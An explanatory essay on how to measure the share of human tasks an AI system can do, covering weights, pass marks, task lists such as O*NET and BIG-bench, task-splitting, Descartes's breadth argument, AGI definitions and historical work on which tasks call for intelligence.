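# Measuring what share of human tasks a machine can do, and whether breadth changes the kind of intelligence

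## What it means to cover a share of human tasks

People often describe an artificial intelligence (AI) system by the share of human tasks it can do. A chatbot like ChatGPT, which writes letters, translates, explains tax rules and repairs computer code, seems to cover a larger share than a pocket calculator, which only does arithmetic. The wish to put a number on breadth is older than computers. In the 1920s, the psychologist Edward Thorndike wrote of the "width" and the "area" of an intellect. In 2005, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson suggested an "employment test" for machines, in a passage that the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reprints. Programs would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines perform acceptably.

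Discussions of this topic tend to conflate how large a share of human tasks a machine can do with whether a machine that does a large share differs in kind from one that does a small share. The first question calls for a measurement, and the answer depends on conventions about what to count. The second is about the nature of the system being measured, and people may disagree about it even when they accept the same measurements. One person may regard a system that does 80 percent of the tasks on some list as just a larger calculator, while another may see a new kind of thing at 30 percent.

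### Tasks, items, weights and pass marks

A task is a type of problem with a stated goal and a way to judge success, such as translating a letter. An item is one instance of a task, such as translating a particular landlord's letter about a broken boiler. Testers can only give a machine items, so they infer from the results how well it does the task. One good translation is therefore weak evidence compared with two hundred.

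The task list is the set of tasks over which someone computes the share, the denominator of the fraction. A weight fixes how much one task counts in the total; a school uses weights when mathematics counts double toward the final grade. The pass mark is the level of performance at which a task counts as done, as when a driving examiner lets a learner make a few small errors and still pass. Coverage is the weighted share of the list on which the machine reaches the pass mark:

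coverage = (sum of the weights of the tasks passed) ÷ (sum of the weights of all tasks on the list)

In symbols, C = Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight of task i, and pᵢ is 1 if the machine reaches the pass mark on that task and 0 otherwise. With equal weights, C is the number of tasks passed divided by the number of tasks listed.

The table rates an imaginary household machine on six tasks. All the numbers are invented. The second column gives the percentage of items in each task that the machine does acceptably. The last two columns give two possible sets of weights: the hours a household spends on each task in a month and the dollars it would pay someone else to do it.

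| Task | Items done acceptably | Weight by hours | Weight by pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 99% | 2 | 6 |
| Chess | 95% | 1 | 1 |
| Translation | 90% | 1 | 5 |
| Planning a trip | 70% | 2 | 3 |
| Comforting a friend | 55% | 6 | 2 |
| Folding laundry | 10% | 8 | 3 |
| Total | | 20 | 20 |

Set the pass mark at 80 percent of items. The machine passes arithmetic, chess and translation. With equal weights its coverage is 3/6, or 50 percent. By hours it is (2 + 1 + 1)/20, or 20 percent, because the household spends most of its time on laundry and on people. By pay it is (6 + 1 + 5)/20, or 60 percent. Other pass marks give other figures for the same machine:

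| Pass mark | Equal weights | By hours | By pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 17% | 10% | 30% |
| 80% | 50% | 20% | 60% |
| 60% | 67% | 30% | 75% |
| 50% | 83% | 60% | 85% |

So the same machine covers anywhere from 10 to 85 percent of the list. The effect of changing the pass mark also depends on the weights. Lowering it from 60 to 50 percent adds one task, comforting a friend, which doubles the share when tasks are weighted by hours but raises it by only ten points when they are weighted by pay.

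Weights can change which of two machines covers more. A second machine that folds laundry perfectly and does nothing else would cover 17 percent of the list with equal weights and a pass mark of 80 percent, compared with 50 percent for the first machine. Weighted by hours, it would cover 40 percent, compared with 20 percent for the first machine.

### Descartes on what breadth shows

The idea that breadth marks a difference in kind dates back to at least 1637, when the French philosopher Descartes asked in *A Discourse on Method* how anyone could tell a person from a very good mechanical imitation. He proposed two tests, one of language and one of action. He argued that a machine might utter words when someone touched it in a certain place, but it could not arrange words to answer whatever people said in its presence, which even the dullest human can do. It might also do many things as well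 as we do, or better, but it would fail at others, and those failures would reveal that it was a machine.

Descartes expected machines to fail because reason is "an universal instrument that is alike available on every occasion", whereas a machine's organs (its working parts) "need a particular arrangement for each particular action". He argued that life presents too many different occasions for any builder to fit a part for each, so a machine would eventually face one it had no part for. A creature with reason would not have this limit.

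In *God's Machines*, Wheeler (2008) treats the language test as a special case of the action test, because the explanation Descartes gives next is not specific to words. Wheeler also points out that Descartes allowed mechanical bodies some memory and some capacity to adjust, so long as each part worked only within its own domain. In present-day terms, Descartes was describing a bundle, meaning a collection of separate narrow systems with a switch that sends each task to the right one.

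It follows that a high score on a few tasks is no evidence of understanding. A clock made of wheels and weights measures time more exactly than any person, and some animals show more skill than we do in certain actions. Descartes argued that if such skill proved a mind, animals would have more reason than we do and would surpass us in everything, which they do not. On this view, the household machine's 10 percent in laundry is evidence that it lacks understanding, despite its 99 percent in arithmetic.

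Descartes called it "morally impossible" for a machine to have enough different parts, and Wheeler, following the philosopher John Cottingham, reads this as impossible for all practical purposes. On that reading, the claim is about engineering, and building such a machine would refute it. Descartes also held that the soul could not arise from matter, but the argument from breadth does not need that premise. The practical reading also makes breadth only a sign of reason, because a machine that coped with everything would probably have something like reason but could conceivably be just an enormous collection of separate parts.

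Descartes's argument doesn't imply any particular coverage figure, since he contrasted an instrument that works everywhere with parts that work only in the situations they were fitted for. Wheeler sees room for a weaker reading, because in the standard English translation reason can be used "in all kinds of situations", which in ordinary speech means a wide range of situations but not every one. On that reading, the gap between people and machines looks more like one of degree. But the suggestion depends heavily on one translator's wording. The older translation has "on every occasion", *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)* has "in all situations", and neither phrase suggests the weaker reading.

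The digital computer is a stronger objection to Descartes' argument. Turing (1950) explained that a single digital computer, given enough storage and speed, can mimic any machine that moves between a limited number of distinct states. Engineers can therefore write a new program for each computing job instead of designing a new machine. This means one body can perform indefinitely many actions, contrary to what Descartes assumed. But Turing added that someone must program the computer afresh for each machine it is to mimic. The computer still needs a "particular arrangement for each particular action", though now in its instructions rather than its organs. It may therefore need too many programs, just as Descartes thought a machine would need too many organs, unless one program can serve for many tasks or the machine can acquire its own programs.

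Wheeler doubted that a general-purpose reasoning program would get far, and he explained why with a story from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot must fetch its power supply from a room that also contains a bomb. The power supply and the bomb are on the same wagon, so when the robot pulls the wagon out, the bomb comes too. A successor that checks every side effect of every plan never moves. The difficulty, which philosophers call the frame problem, is to pick out what is relevant without first examining everything. Special-purpose parts avoid it because each has access only to what its job requires, but they are still open to the old objection that nobody can build enough of them. This was a fair account of the difficulty in 2008, before large language models, and it does not settle what later systems can do. Erion (2001), in *The Cartesian Test for Automatism*, similarly read the action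 test as a test of common sense and recommended it to AI researchers as a guide.

### Narrow and general AI

AI researchers draw a similar contrast between narrow systems, which work in a limited domain such as chess or speech recognition, and general systems, which would handle a wide range of tasks, as a person does. The label "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s among researchers who thought their field had shrunk to single-task projects like IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, according to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research at the time, remembers that the term made everyone else's work sound frivolous. Breadth is a matter of degree. A language model is far broader than a chess program, and nobody has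 fixed the point at which a broad system becomes general. Ben Goertzel, an early advocate of AGI research, nevertheless hypothesized that broad systems differ in kind from narrow ones.

Many definitions of general AI are at bottom coverage figures with a threshold attached, and this is why the share matters to people who may have no interest in measurement. OpenAI's charter speaks of systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Pathways to AGI* (2026) quotes Google's definition, along with the preference of Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, for the term "transformative AI" and a threshold in "money-weighted" jobs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) collects others, among them "high-level machine intelligence", which is common in surveys of experts, and "top human-expert dominating AI". Set out by their parts, they look like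 this:

| Definition | Task list | Weights | Pass mark | Share required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AGI | cognitive tasks | none given | at least as capable as humans | "most" |
| OpenAI's AGI | economically valuable work | unclear | better than humans | "most" |
| High-level machine intelligence | human professions | none given | at least as good as a typical human | "most" |
| Top human-expert dominating AI | cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | none given | at least as good as the best professionals | "virtually all" |
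| Mann's transformative AI | jobs | money | an "Economic Turing Test" | 50% |

Only Mann gives both a weight and a number. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* likewise criticizes OpenAI's wording as ambiguous about which tasks qualify and what "most" means. The ambiguity affects the result. If "most" means more than half, the household machine, with its pass mark of 80 percent, does most of its list when tasks are weighted by pay, but not when they are weighted by hours, and it falls just short when every task counts equally.

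Some researchers define general intelligence by the ability to acquire new skills rather than by a list of tasks. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, contrasts definitions based on set tasks with this tradition, in which an intelligent machine can learn to do tasks that it has never seen and that nobody has prepared it for. On this view, a machine that does a large share of the tasks on a known list may show only how thoroughly its makers prepared it.

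Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, fully accepts that today's large models cover many tasks but denies that this changes the kind of intelligence they have. He argues that more data and computing power turn narrow intelligence into "broader narrow intelligence". Besides coverage, he requires that a system adapt to a new task without a human redesigning or retuning it, where he sees partial progress, and that it change its own structure to suit the problem, where he sees almost none. Much of his verdict depends on that last requirement, which he stipulates. A reader who does not think that a general system must be able to rebuild itself has little reason to accept the verdict in full.

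### The choices behind a figure

Removing laundry folding from the six-task list raises the machine's coverage from 50 to 60 percent, with equal weights and a pass mark of 80 percent, though its abilities have not changed. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) make a similar cut in *A Definition of AGI*, leaving out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind and not its sensors and actuators. Mitchell's history in Scientific American gives a less flattering account, in which machines kept struggling to handle objects and common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world, until the term came to mean what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) classes the decision whether to count tasks that need a body as value-laden either way, because it carries assumptions about which tasks are valuable.

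The share also depends on how finely work is divided into tasks. Counting translation as five tasks instead of one, with a separate entry for each of five languages the machine handles well, raises the machine's score from three of six tasks (50 percent) to seven of ten (70 percent). *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), an economics paper, assumes that human work breaks down into unchanging "atomistic" tasks. That is a sensible simplification in a model of wages, but there is no agreed list of such tasks to count.

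Even a complete list of human tasks would leave out anything humans can't do. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) points out that tests of intelligence contain only problems people can do, since there would be no purpose in setting others. Doing every task on the list would therefore not show that a machine is general in any wider sense, and a machine with great abilities that no human has would get no credit for them.

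The result also depends on which people the machine is compared with. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) observes that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort. A machine could comfort a friend as well as a tired neighbour does and still fall short of a trained counsellor. Conditions matter too, since a translator with a dictionary and a free afternoon sets a different standard from one working quickly from memory.

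Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a definition of AGI based on performance, but failed under definitions based on levels of capability, psychological test profile and skill at learning. Under an economic definition it remained undecided because evidence that machines were replacing labour was lacking. One author did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so newer systems might change some of the verdicts. A system that did everything well would presumably satisfy all of these definitions, but whether a less capable system counts as AGI can depend on the definition used.

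## Drawing up the list of tasks

The choice of six tasks for the imaginary household machine was arbitrary. A list that other people can use needs a rule for when two tasks are the same, so that they can count the tasks. It also needs a stated scope, such as paid work in one country or whatever a person can do at a computer, so that readers can tell whether a missing task was left out on purpose. If the list is too long to test in full, testers need a way to draw a sample that doesn't favour the tasks that are easiest to test.

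### Existing lists

The European Union met this problem while negotiating its AI Act, which had to separate general-purpose systems from those with a fixed purpose. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, found that the competing definitions all relied on some idea of "distinct tasks", and that regulators still had to settle what makes a task distinct. They cite a survey of EU start-ups in which 45 percent said their systems were general purpose under the draft definition and 13 percent were not sure.

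One proposal would have counted a system as general purpose if it could foreseeably do a broad range of tasks, for example ten, from an official EU list. No official list existed, so Uuk and colleagues suggested possible substitutes, including two lists from O*NET, a United States database of occupations, and BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models.

| List | Entries | Example of an entry | One entry as a share of the list |
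|---|---|---|---|
| O*NET task statements | about 19,500 | operating computer-assisted engineering software | 0.005% |
| O*NET intermediate work activities | about 300 | analysing data | 0.33% |
| BIG-bench | 213 | identifying legal moves in a chess position | 0.47% |

Ten tasks make up almost 5 percent of BIG-bench but only about 0.05 percent of the O*NET statements, so the same threshold would be far stricter on one list than on the other. The lists also differ in scope. O*NET covers paid occupations, including physical ones, so unpaid tasks such as comforting a friend fall outside it. BIG-bench includes questions about chess positions and random logical expressions, which hardly anyone is paid to answer, but no physical tasks such as doing laundry.

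O*NET lists "recommending" economic policies and "advising on" economic policies as separate tasks. Uuk and colleagues point out that a list with broader categories could put both under one heading. A machine that writes good policy memos would then get credit for one task instead of two. If the 19,500 task statements were divided evenly among the 300 work activities, each activity would cover 65 statements, so getting from one list to the other takes many such grouping decisions. Broad entries reduce overlap but can be too abstract to test. It's hard to say, for example, what would count as passing "analysing data".

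Any such list also needs updating, because new products and technologies create new tasks. And once a legal duty depends on how many tasks a system can do, developers have a reason to make it fail some on purpose. Besides counting tasks, Uuk and colleagues considered three ways to identify a general-purpose system: how well it performs, how easily it adapts to new tasks, and whether it develops new abilities as it grows.

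A written list of tasks can omit part of the work it describes. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) cites studies of workplaces in which workers, managers and executives all did more than their instructions prescribed. A machine could therefore do every listed task in a job and still leave part of the job undone.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues prefer to count the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform. This avoids compiling a list of human tasks, and it suits their purpose of asking how much outsiders should depend on general systems. But it gives some odd results. A language model with trillions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) counts as specialised if its only service is to predict the next piece of text. So does a large company that sells one service, even though its staff do accounting, sales and personnel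 management every day. The count for the language model also depends on what a request is. Someone who can only ask for the next piece of text can still type a letter, add "in Spanish:", and get a translation. El-Mhamdi and colleagues recognize this ambiguity and concede that their definition is not fully rigorous. They note that when a social media company uses a language model to translate messages, the use could be called "social media", "translation" or "next-token prediction", and the system looks more or less general depending on the choice.

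### Splitting a task

Dividing a task into smaller ones can change a machine's coverage even when its abilities stay the same. Suppose a machine does 5 of the 10 tasks on a list, with every task counting equally, so its coverage is 50 percent. If one of the failed tasks is split into 41 smaller ones, and the machine fails all of those too, its coverage drops to 5 of 50, or 10 percent. If one of the passed tasks is split instead, and the machine passes all 41 parts, its coverage rises to 45 of 50, or 90 percent.

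Suppose a machine passes p of n tasks. Splitting a failed task into k failed parts changes its coverage to p/(n + k − 1), while splitting a passed task into k passed parts changes it to (p + k − 1)/(n + k − 1). As k grows, coverage approaches zero in the first case and 100 percent in the second. Someone who can choose which tasks to split can therefore get almost any coverage figure.

Failed tasks often have parts that the machine can do. A robot that can't fold a shirt may still find it in the basket, recognize it as a shirt and tell the front from the back. If the machine in the example passes 30 of the 41 parts of the task it failed, its coverage rises to 35 of 50, or 70 percent. Splitting the task shows where the machine gets stuck, but the machine still can't do the whole task, even though its coverage is higher.

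If a task on the list is split into parts, dividing its weight among them would keep the total the same when a machine passes all the parts or fails them all. But someone would still have to decide which version of the list was the original.

A better remedy would be a rule for deciding when two entries are really one task. Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, offers a formal one. He measures a task's difficulty by the logarithm of the number of computing steps needed to find an acceptable way of doing it, including the steps spent trying out and checking candidates. He then mixes two tasks by tossing a coin, possibly biased, before each trial to choose between them. If the mixture is no more difficult than the first task alone, the first task "covers" the second. If each covers the other, they are equivalent.

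The same idea gives a distance between tasks. Writing h for difficulty, the distance is

d = 2h(equal mixture of A and B) − h(A) − h(B)

Suppose tasks A and B each have a difficulty of 10 (the numbers are invented). If one method does both, the mixture also has a difficulty of 10, and the distance is 20 − 10 − 10 = 0. If the mixture has a difficulty of 14, the distance is 28 − 10 − 10 = 8. "Recommending" and "advising on" economic policies would presumably be very close together.

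Hernández-Orallo applies the covering rule to adding two numbers. Someone could split addition into sums of the form 0 + x, which are trivial, and all other sums, which are as hard as the whole task. Anyone who can do the other sums can also do 0 + x. Someone could also separate sums that need carrying from sums that don't, or make 1 + 5 a task of its own, which a machine could simply memorize. The splitting could go on forever because there are infinitely many sums. The covering rule gives a person counting tasks grounds to count addition once, because a general method for addition does all of them.

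The rule is hard to apply. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that his measures of difficulty may take a lot of computation for many tasks, and it's unclear how anyone would compute one for advising on economic policy. He also leaves open the possibility that the breadth of a task "is not a meaningful notion".

### A theory of tasks

Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016), in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, approach the problem as engineers. An aircraft designer who has to move 300 passengers across the Atlantic within eight hours can turn that task into requirements for the aircraft, then vary the wind speed or runway length and know what difference each change makes. AI researchers have no comparable method and pick tasks case by case. They can infer little about question answering from a result in a board game because nobody knows how the two tasks are related.

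A theory of how tasks relate to one another would let researchers compare systems that had never taken the same test. In *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues think this is the only realistic hope, because AI systems differ too much in design and purpose for one set of tests to measure everything about all of them.

Thórisson and colleagues want a theory of tasks to describe each task by measurable properties. These include how much of the situation the performer can observe and control, whether the same action always has the same effect, how long feedback takes to arrive, whether the surroundings change on their own, and what instructions the performer gets. The theory should also estimate the time and energy a task requires and the consequences of errors. It should be able to break tasks into parts and build new ones by combining or varying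 old ones.

Their definitions start with a world, which consists of variables, the values they can take, the laws by which they change and a starting state. A problem adds goal states and forbidden states to a world. A solution is a sequence of actions that reaches every goal state and no forbidden state. A task is a problem that someone has assigned to a performer, together with how they explained it.

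They illustrate this with a simplified drive. A vehicle with a mass of 2 starts at position 2 with 10 units of energy, and must get past position 10 in under 5 seconds with some energy left. The driver sees only the position and controls only the power, from 0 to 10. At full power the vehicle reaches the target in 2.863 seconds, but it uses up its energy in the first second. At a power of 0.15 it arrives with 8.52 units left, but takes 9.865 seconds. By the same equations, a constant power of 1.5 would meet both conditions, taking about 4.6 seconds and leaving about 3.1 units. Adding wind, hills or friction would give harder tasks in the same family, and because the variables are explicit, one can say exactly how each task differs from the original.

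Thórisson and colleagues suggest dividing a larger task until its parts resemble tasks whose properties they can calculate. One such property is the fraction of all possible action sequences that solve the task, which is the chance that someone acting at random would succeed. When one task follows another, the fractions multiply, so three steps that each have a 1 in 10 chance have a 1 in 1,000 chance together.

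In *Towards a Theory of Causally Grounded Tasks*, a master's thesis that Thórisson supervised, Belenchia proposes dividing a task wherever separate mechanisms do the work. Opening a bicycle lock with a known three-digit code has three parts if each digit has its own wheel, but only two if a single wheel, running from 00 to 99, sets the first two digits together. The structure of the lock, rather than the person making the list, determines the number of parts. Belenchia also ignores anything that has no effect on the outcome. If three switches control a light, adding 997 switches that do nothing may make the task harder to learn, but it remains the same task.

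However, Belenchia treats the level of detail as part of the task. An electronic circuit can be described by its logic, its components or the chemistry inside them, and each description has different mechanisms and therefore different parts. Someone must choose the level before applying the rule. The performer's sensors and limbs limit how fine the detail can usefully be, but Belenchia also counts the performer's body as part of the task, which makes coverage harder to measure. Washing dishes with robot arms is then a different task from washing them with a swarm of tiny robots, and presumably from washing them by hand. If a person and a machine can never have quite the same task, it's unclear what it would mean for the machine to do a share of the person's tasks. A practical list has to ignore some of these differences, and the theory doesn't yet specify which.

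Progress toward a theory of tasks has been slow. Thórisson and colleagues wrote in 2016 that none existed and that researchers would have to build one piece by piece. *FraMoTEC* (Thorarensen, Thórisson and colleagues, 2016) presented a framework for assembling test tasks from modules. Five years later, Belenchia still found no comprehensive theory and called the thesis a first step. Its main worked example is a cart that must keep a pole balanced upright, a task very different from most of the entries in O*NET.

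### Whether basic tasks would help

If everyone agreed on a set of basic tasks from which all larger tasks are built, nobody could change a coverage figure by splitting one task into several. Economists sometimes assume such basic tasks exist, as in the model of "atomistic" tasks in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*.

Computation does have elementary units. As El-Mhamdi and colleagues recount, the mathematicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing argued in 1936 that any function a machine can compute is a combination of very simple mechanical operations. But these operations are useless as a task list because any ordinary processor performs all of them. An office computer from 1990 would have a coverage of 100 percent, the same as the most advanced language model, even though the two differ in which combinations of operations they can carry out.

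Basic tasks would therefore have to be larger than that, and nobody has found a natural size for them. Larger tasks also tend to divide in more than one way. *Understanding Real-World AI Planning Domains* (2023) describes the task of getting more light into a meeting room, either by raising the blinds or by turning on lamps. A machine that can work the blinds but not the lamps can brighten the room in daytime. It isn't obvious whether the list should count this as one basic task or two, or whether the machine passes. The lamp method can even contain the original task, since one way to brighten the room is to turn on one lamp and then brighten the room some more.

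Some tasks are hard to break down because the people who do them can't explain how. El-Mhamdi and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can comfort a friend, but few could list the steps, and two people who tried would probably write different lists. Researchers might solve this problem if they could observe the steps directly, but they would still have to choose a level of detail. For now, a set of basic tasks would be one more convention, though it could be useful if people used it consistently to compare machines.

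### Sampling from a list

Testing a machine on 19,500 tasks is usually impractical, so testers may draw some at random. Suppose they draw 200 from a list and the machine passes 114 of them, or 57 percent. The usual formula for the 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.069

or about 7 percentage points. The machine's coverage of the whole list is then probably between 50 and 64 percent, in the sense that if testers drew many such samples, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the true figure. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. With 800 tasks it would be about 3.4 points.

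The calculation assumes that every task had the same chance of being drawn and that testers judged each one correctly. Leaving out tasks that are awkward to stage, such as calming an angry customer in person, breaks the first assumption, and a larger sample won't fix this. Testers can run all 213 tasks in BIG-bench, so the result has no sampling error for that list. But its makers assembled the tasks to test language models and did not draw them at random from human activity, so the result has no known margin of error for any wider set of tasks.

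Even a perfect sample represents only the list it came from. The margin of 7 points doesn't cover the chance that a different list would have given 30 percent. Bieger and colleagues point out that every evaluation is relative to some collection of tasks. They recommend using as wide a range of tasks as possible and stating how far the results should generalize.

Under the definition in *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026), calling a system general has no meaning until someone states the family of tasks, how often each comes up, the measure of success and the resources allowed. Majumdar also argues that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as general. An ordinary coverage figure is less sensitive, because replacing 1 percent of an equally weighted list can move the result by at most one percentage point. Small changes matter most when a definition sets a threshold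 and the system is only just above it.

### A list with no limits

Majumdar argues that we can't avoid these choices by putting every possible task on the list, because an unrestricted list would include undecidable problems, which no computing procedure can solve in every case. The best known is the halting problem, which is determining whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program always answered this correctly. Someone could write a second program that runs the first one on its own code and then does the opposite, stopping if the answer is "runs forever" and running forever if the answer is "stops". Either answer would be wrong, so no such program can exist, even with more data or faster computers.

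A machine that can do literally any task is therefore impossible. Majumdar says that if we shorten the list until a machine could do everything on it, "universal problem solver" just means a system that is competent within the limits we chose.

One reply is to count a task as solved even if the machine sometimes fails. Majumdar allows for a weaker meaning of "solve" but thinks it would have to be so weak as to be empty. That seems too strong, since a program that correctly judged 95 percent of the software people actually write would be very useful. But the 95 percent would mean little without the restriction to software people actually write.

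If the list of tasks is infinite and every task has the same positive weight, the total weight is infinite and the share a machine can do is undefined. To measure a share of such a list, someone also has to choose how much each kind of task counts or how often to assume it comes up.

A list of human tasks includes only what people can do, so it leaves out the halting problem, which nobody has a method for solving in every case. Definitions of general AI usually narrow the list further, to cognitive tasks or economically valuable work.

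## Deciding which tasks call for intelligence

In *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, from a 1921 symposium on intelligence, Thorndike imagined people sorting human behaviour by whether it mainly involved intellect, character, skill, taste or temperament. He guessed that they would agree in "say, ninety per cent of the cases", but very seldom if they tried to make the division absolute, because most behaviour is mixed. A great scholar's achievement may owe something to eye muscles that make reading a pleasure. It's easy to tell hoeing corn from studying botany, but many activities fall between the two.

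Measuring what share of the tasks that call for intelligence a machine can do requires deciding which tasks those are. With equal weights and a pass mark of 80 percent, the household machine covers 50 percent of its six tasks. It covers 75 percent if only arithmetic, chess, translation and trip planning call for intelligence, and 100 percent if only arithmetic and chess do.

### Sorting by definition

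The psychologist Louis Guttman proposed that an item belongs in an intelligence test if it poses a cognitive task and an objective rule orders the possible answers from right to wrong. "What is 8 × 7?" qualifies because 56 is the right answer under the rules of arithmetic, while "Do you enjoy arithmetic?" doesn't because no answer is wrong. Each item either qualifies or doesn't, regardless of who takes the test, so testers can apply Guttman's criterion to machines as easily as to people.

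Guttman's test works less well on longer tasks. A translation can contain plain errors, but two good translators may disagree about which of two correct versions is better, and no objective rule will settle it. Comforting a friend fails the test altogether, though many people would say it takes intelligence to know what a grieving friend needs to hear. Thorndike's definition of intellect, "the power of good responses from the point of view of truth or fact", has the same gap.

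Guttman's rule also leaves the word "cognitive" undefined. A tester could order folded shirts from right to wrong by measuring how far each departs from a perfect rectangle, so only the word "cognitive" excludes folding laundry. The rule is good at separating intelligence tests from attitude questionnaires, but it doesn't separate demanding tasks from trivial ones, since very easy items such as picking the larger of 3 and 5 also qualify.

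### Sorting by correlation

Another approach is to give many people both a task and a broad intelligence test, and see whether those who pass the task tend to do well on the test. The correlation between the two would be 1 if they matched perfectly and 0 if they were unrelated. In *The Measurement of Intelligence* (1927), Thorndike, Bregman and colleagues did this with 668 eleventh-grade pupils and 30 short tasks in understanding sentences. They compared success on each task with the pupils' average score on two forms of a longer examination, taken a year apart, and called the result the task's "intellectualness".

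The correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.55. Four of the 30 tasks show that intellectualness in this sense is different from difficulty:

| Task | Pupils who succeeded | Correlation with the examination |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 57% | 0.28 |
| 29 | 57% | 0.45 |
| 25 | 70% | 0.32 |
| 20 | 70% | 0.49 |

Tasks 14 and 29 were equally hard, but success on task 29 was a much better sign of a high score. Thorndike and colleagues recommended leaving a task out of a test unless its correlation, or the average correlation for similar tasks, was above 0.30. Applying this rule to each task's own correlation would remove three of the 30, including task 14. But task 14's correlation had a margin of error of about 0.045, so the task might well have stayed in with other pupils.

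In a larger set of 99 reading and vocabulary tasks, the correlations ranged from −0.45 to 0.67. Where the correlation was negative, pupils who passed the task tended to do worse on the examination. The researchers estimated that the limited number of pupils explained only about a fifth of this variation.

They nevertheless concluded that nobody can measure the intellectual difficulty of a single brief task, because success depends too much on whether a person knows a particular word or grew up in a city. They compared it to judging a man's total wealth by the real estate he owns in Boston. So they combined many tasks of different kinds. Among 240 college graduates, sets of ten tasks of one kind correlated on average 0.59 with a large mixed test, while sets of ten that mixed four kinds correlated 0.72.

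Sorting tasks by correlation works only if the longer examination measures intelligence. Thorndike and colleagues described theirs as a selection of tests representing a consensus of psychologists about the symptoms of intellect, so the correlations depended on expert opinion. A different examination could rank the tasks differently. In 1921 Thorndike expected a 12-year-old's test scores to predict "book-learning" rather accurately, thinking about machines or crops less accurately, and dealing with people perhaps less accurately still. Comforting a friend would presumably rank as less intellectual if the standard were a school examination than if it were a measure of how well someone gets on with others.

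### Sorting by expert judgement

Researchers could ask experts which tasks call for intelligence. Experts can quickly judge any task, including one that nobody has tested, but it is hard to know whether their judgments are right.

Thorndike and colleagues studied a closely related question, how well experts judge a task's difficulty. They gathered twenty sets of ratings of about 1,200 tasks, mostly from psychologists and including two sets by Thorndike himself. When they split the ratings into two groups of ten, the totals correlated 0.98. But the ratings correlated only 0.62 to 0.79 with the results of people who had taken the tests, among them 180 adults with intellectual disabilities in two institutions and 240 college graduates. Test results from similar groups of people correlated 0.94 or more with each other, so erratic results don't explain the lower correlations.

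The experts agreed closely with one another but shared some mistakes, such as consistently overestimating the difficulty of easy sentence-completion tasks. Thorndike and colleagues still thought such ratings were good enough for a first selection of tasks, provided that someone tested the selection afterwards. Difficulty is easier to check than whether a task calls for intelligence, because a tester can count how many people fail. If experts can agree about difficulty and still be wrong, their agreement that a task calls for intelligence is weak evidence that it does.

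### Rating what each item demands

A yes-or-no answer may not suit a mixed task. Tolan and colleagues were more specific in an earlier study, marking which abilities from a list each task required. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, replaced those yes-or-no marks with levels in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2026). They wrote 18 scales that run from 0, for no demand, to "5+". Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover other things that make an item harder.

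Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) gave two examples in the preprint of the same paper. In a well-known test for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. This test might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A puzzle about which conclusions follow from four statements such as "all A are B" and "some B are C" might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other minds.

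Volume, one of the two remaining scales, reflects how long the item would take a competent person. If an exercise contains ten simple additions and counts as passed only when all ten are right, someone who gets each one right 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, will pass about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The exercise is harder than a single addition but requires no more mathematical reasoning. Anyone who sorted tasks by failure rate alone would mistake the extra length for extra intellectual demand.

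Zhou and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, on the scales. They called the result ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". To check the ratings, five people rated a sample of the items, and their agreement with one another averaged 0.83 on an index where 1 is perfect. GPT-4o's agreement with the ratings they settled on after discussion averaged 0.86.

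The 1927 results are a reason not to rely on agreement alone. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the ratings could predict which items a model would get right. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an account of the research, the predictions were about 88 percent accurate for models such as GPT-4o. That figure is hard to interpret on its own, because always predicting success would be 80 percent accurate for a model that passes 80 percent of the items. But the predictions beat those of other methods, especially on unfamiliar benchmarks, which suggests that the scales measure something real about the items.

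The ratings also show that tests sharing a label like "reasoning" can make quite different demands. One fairly small model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 90.5 percent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. On OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, it scored 61.8 percent on the easy part and 13.3 percent on the hard part. It scored 59.1 percent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that demanded less reasoning than the easy olympiad problems but also demanded scientific knowledge.

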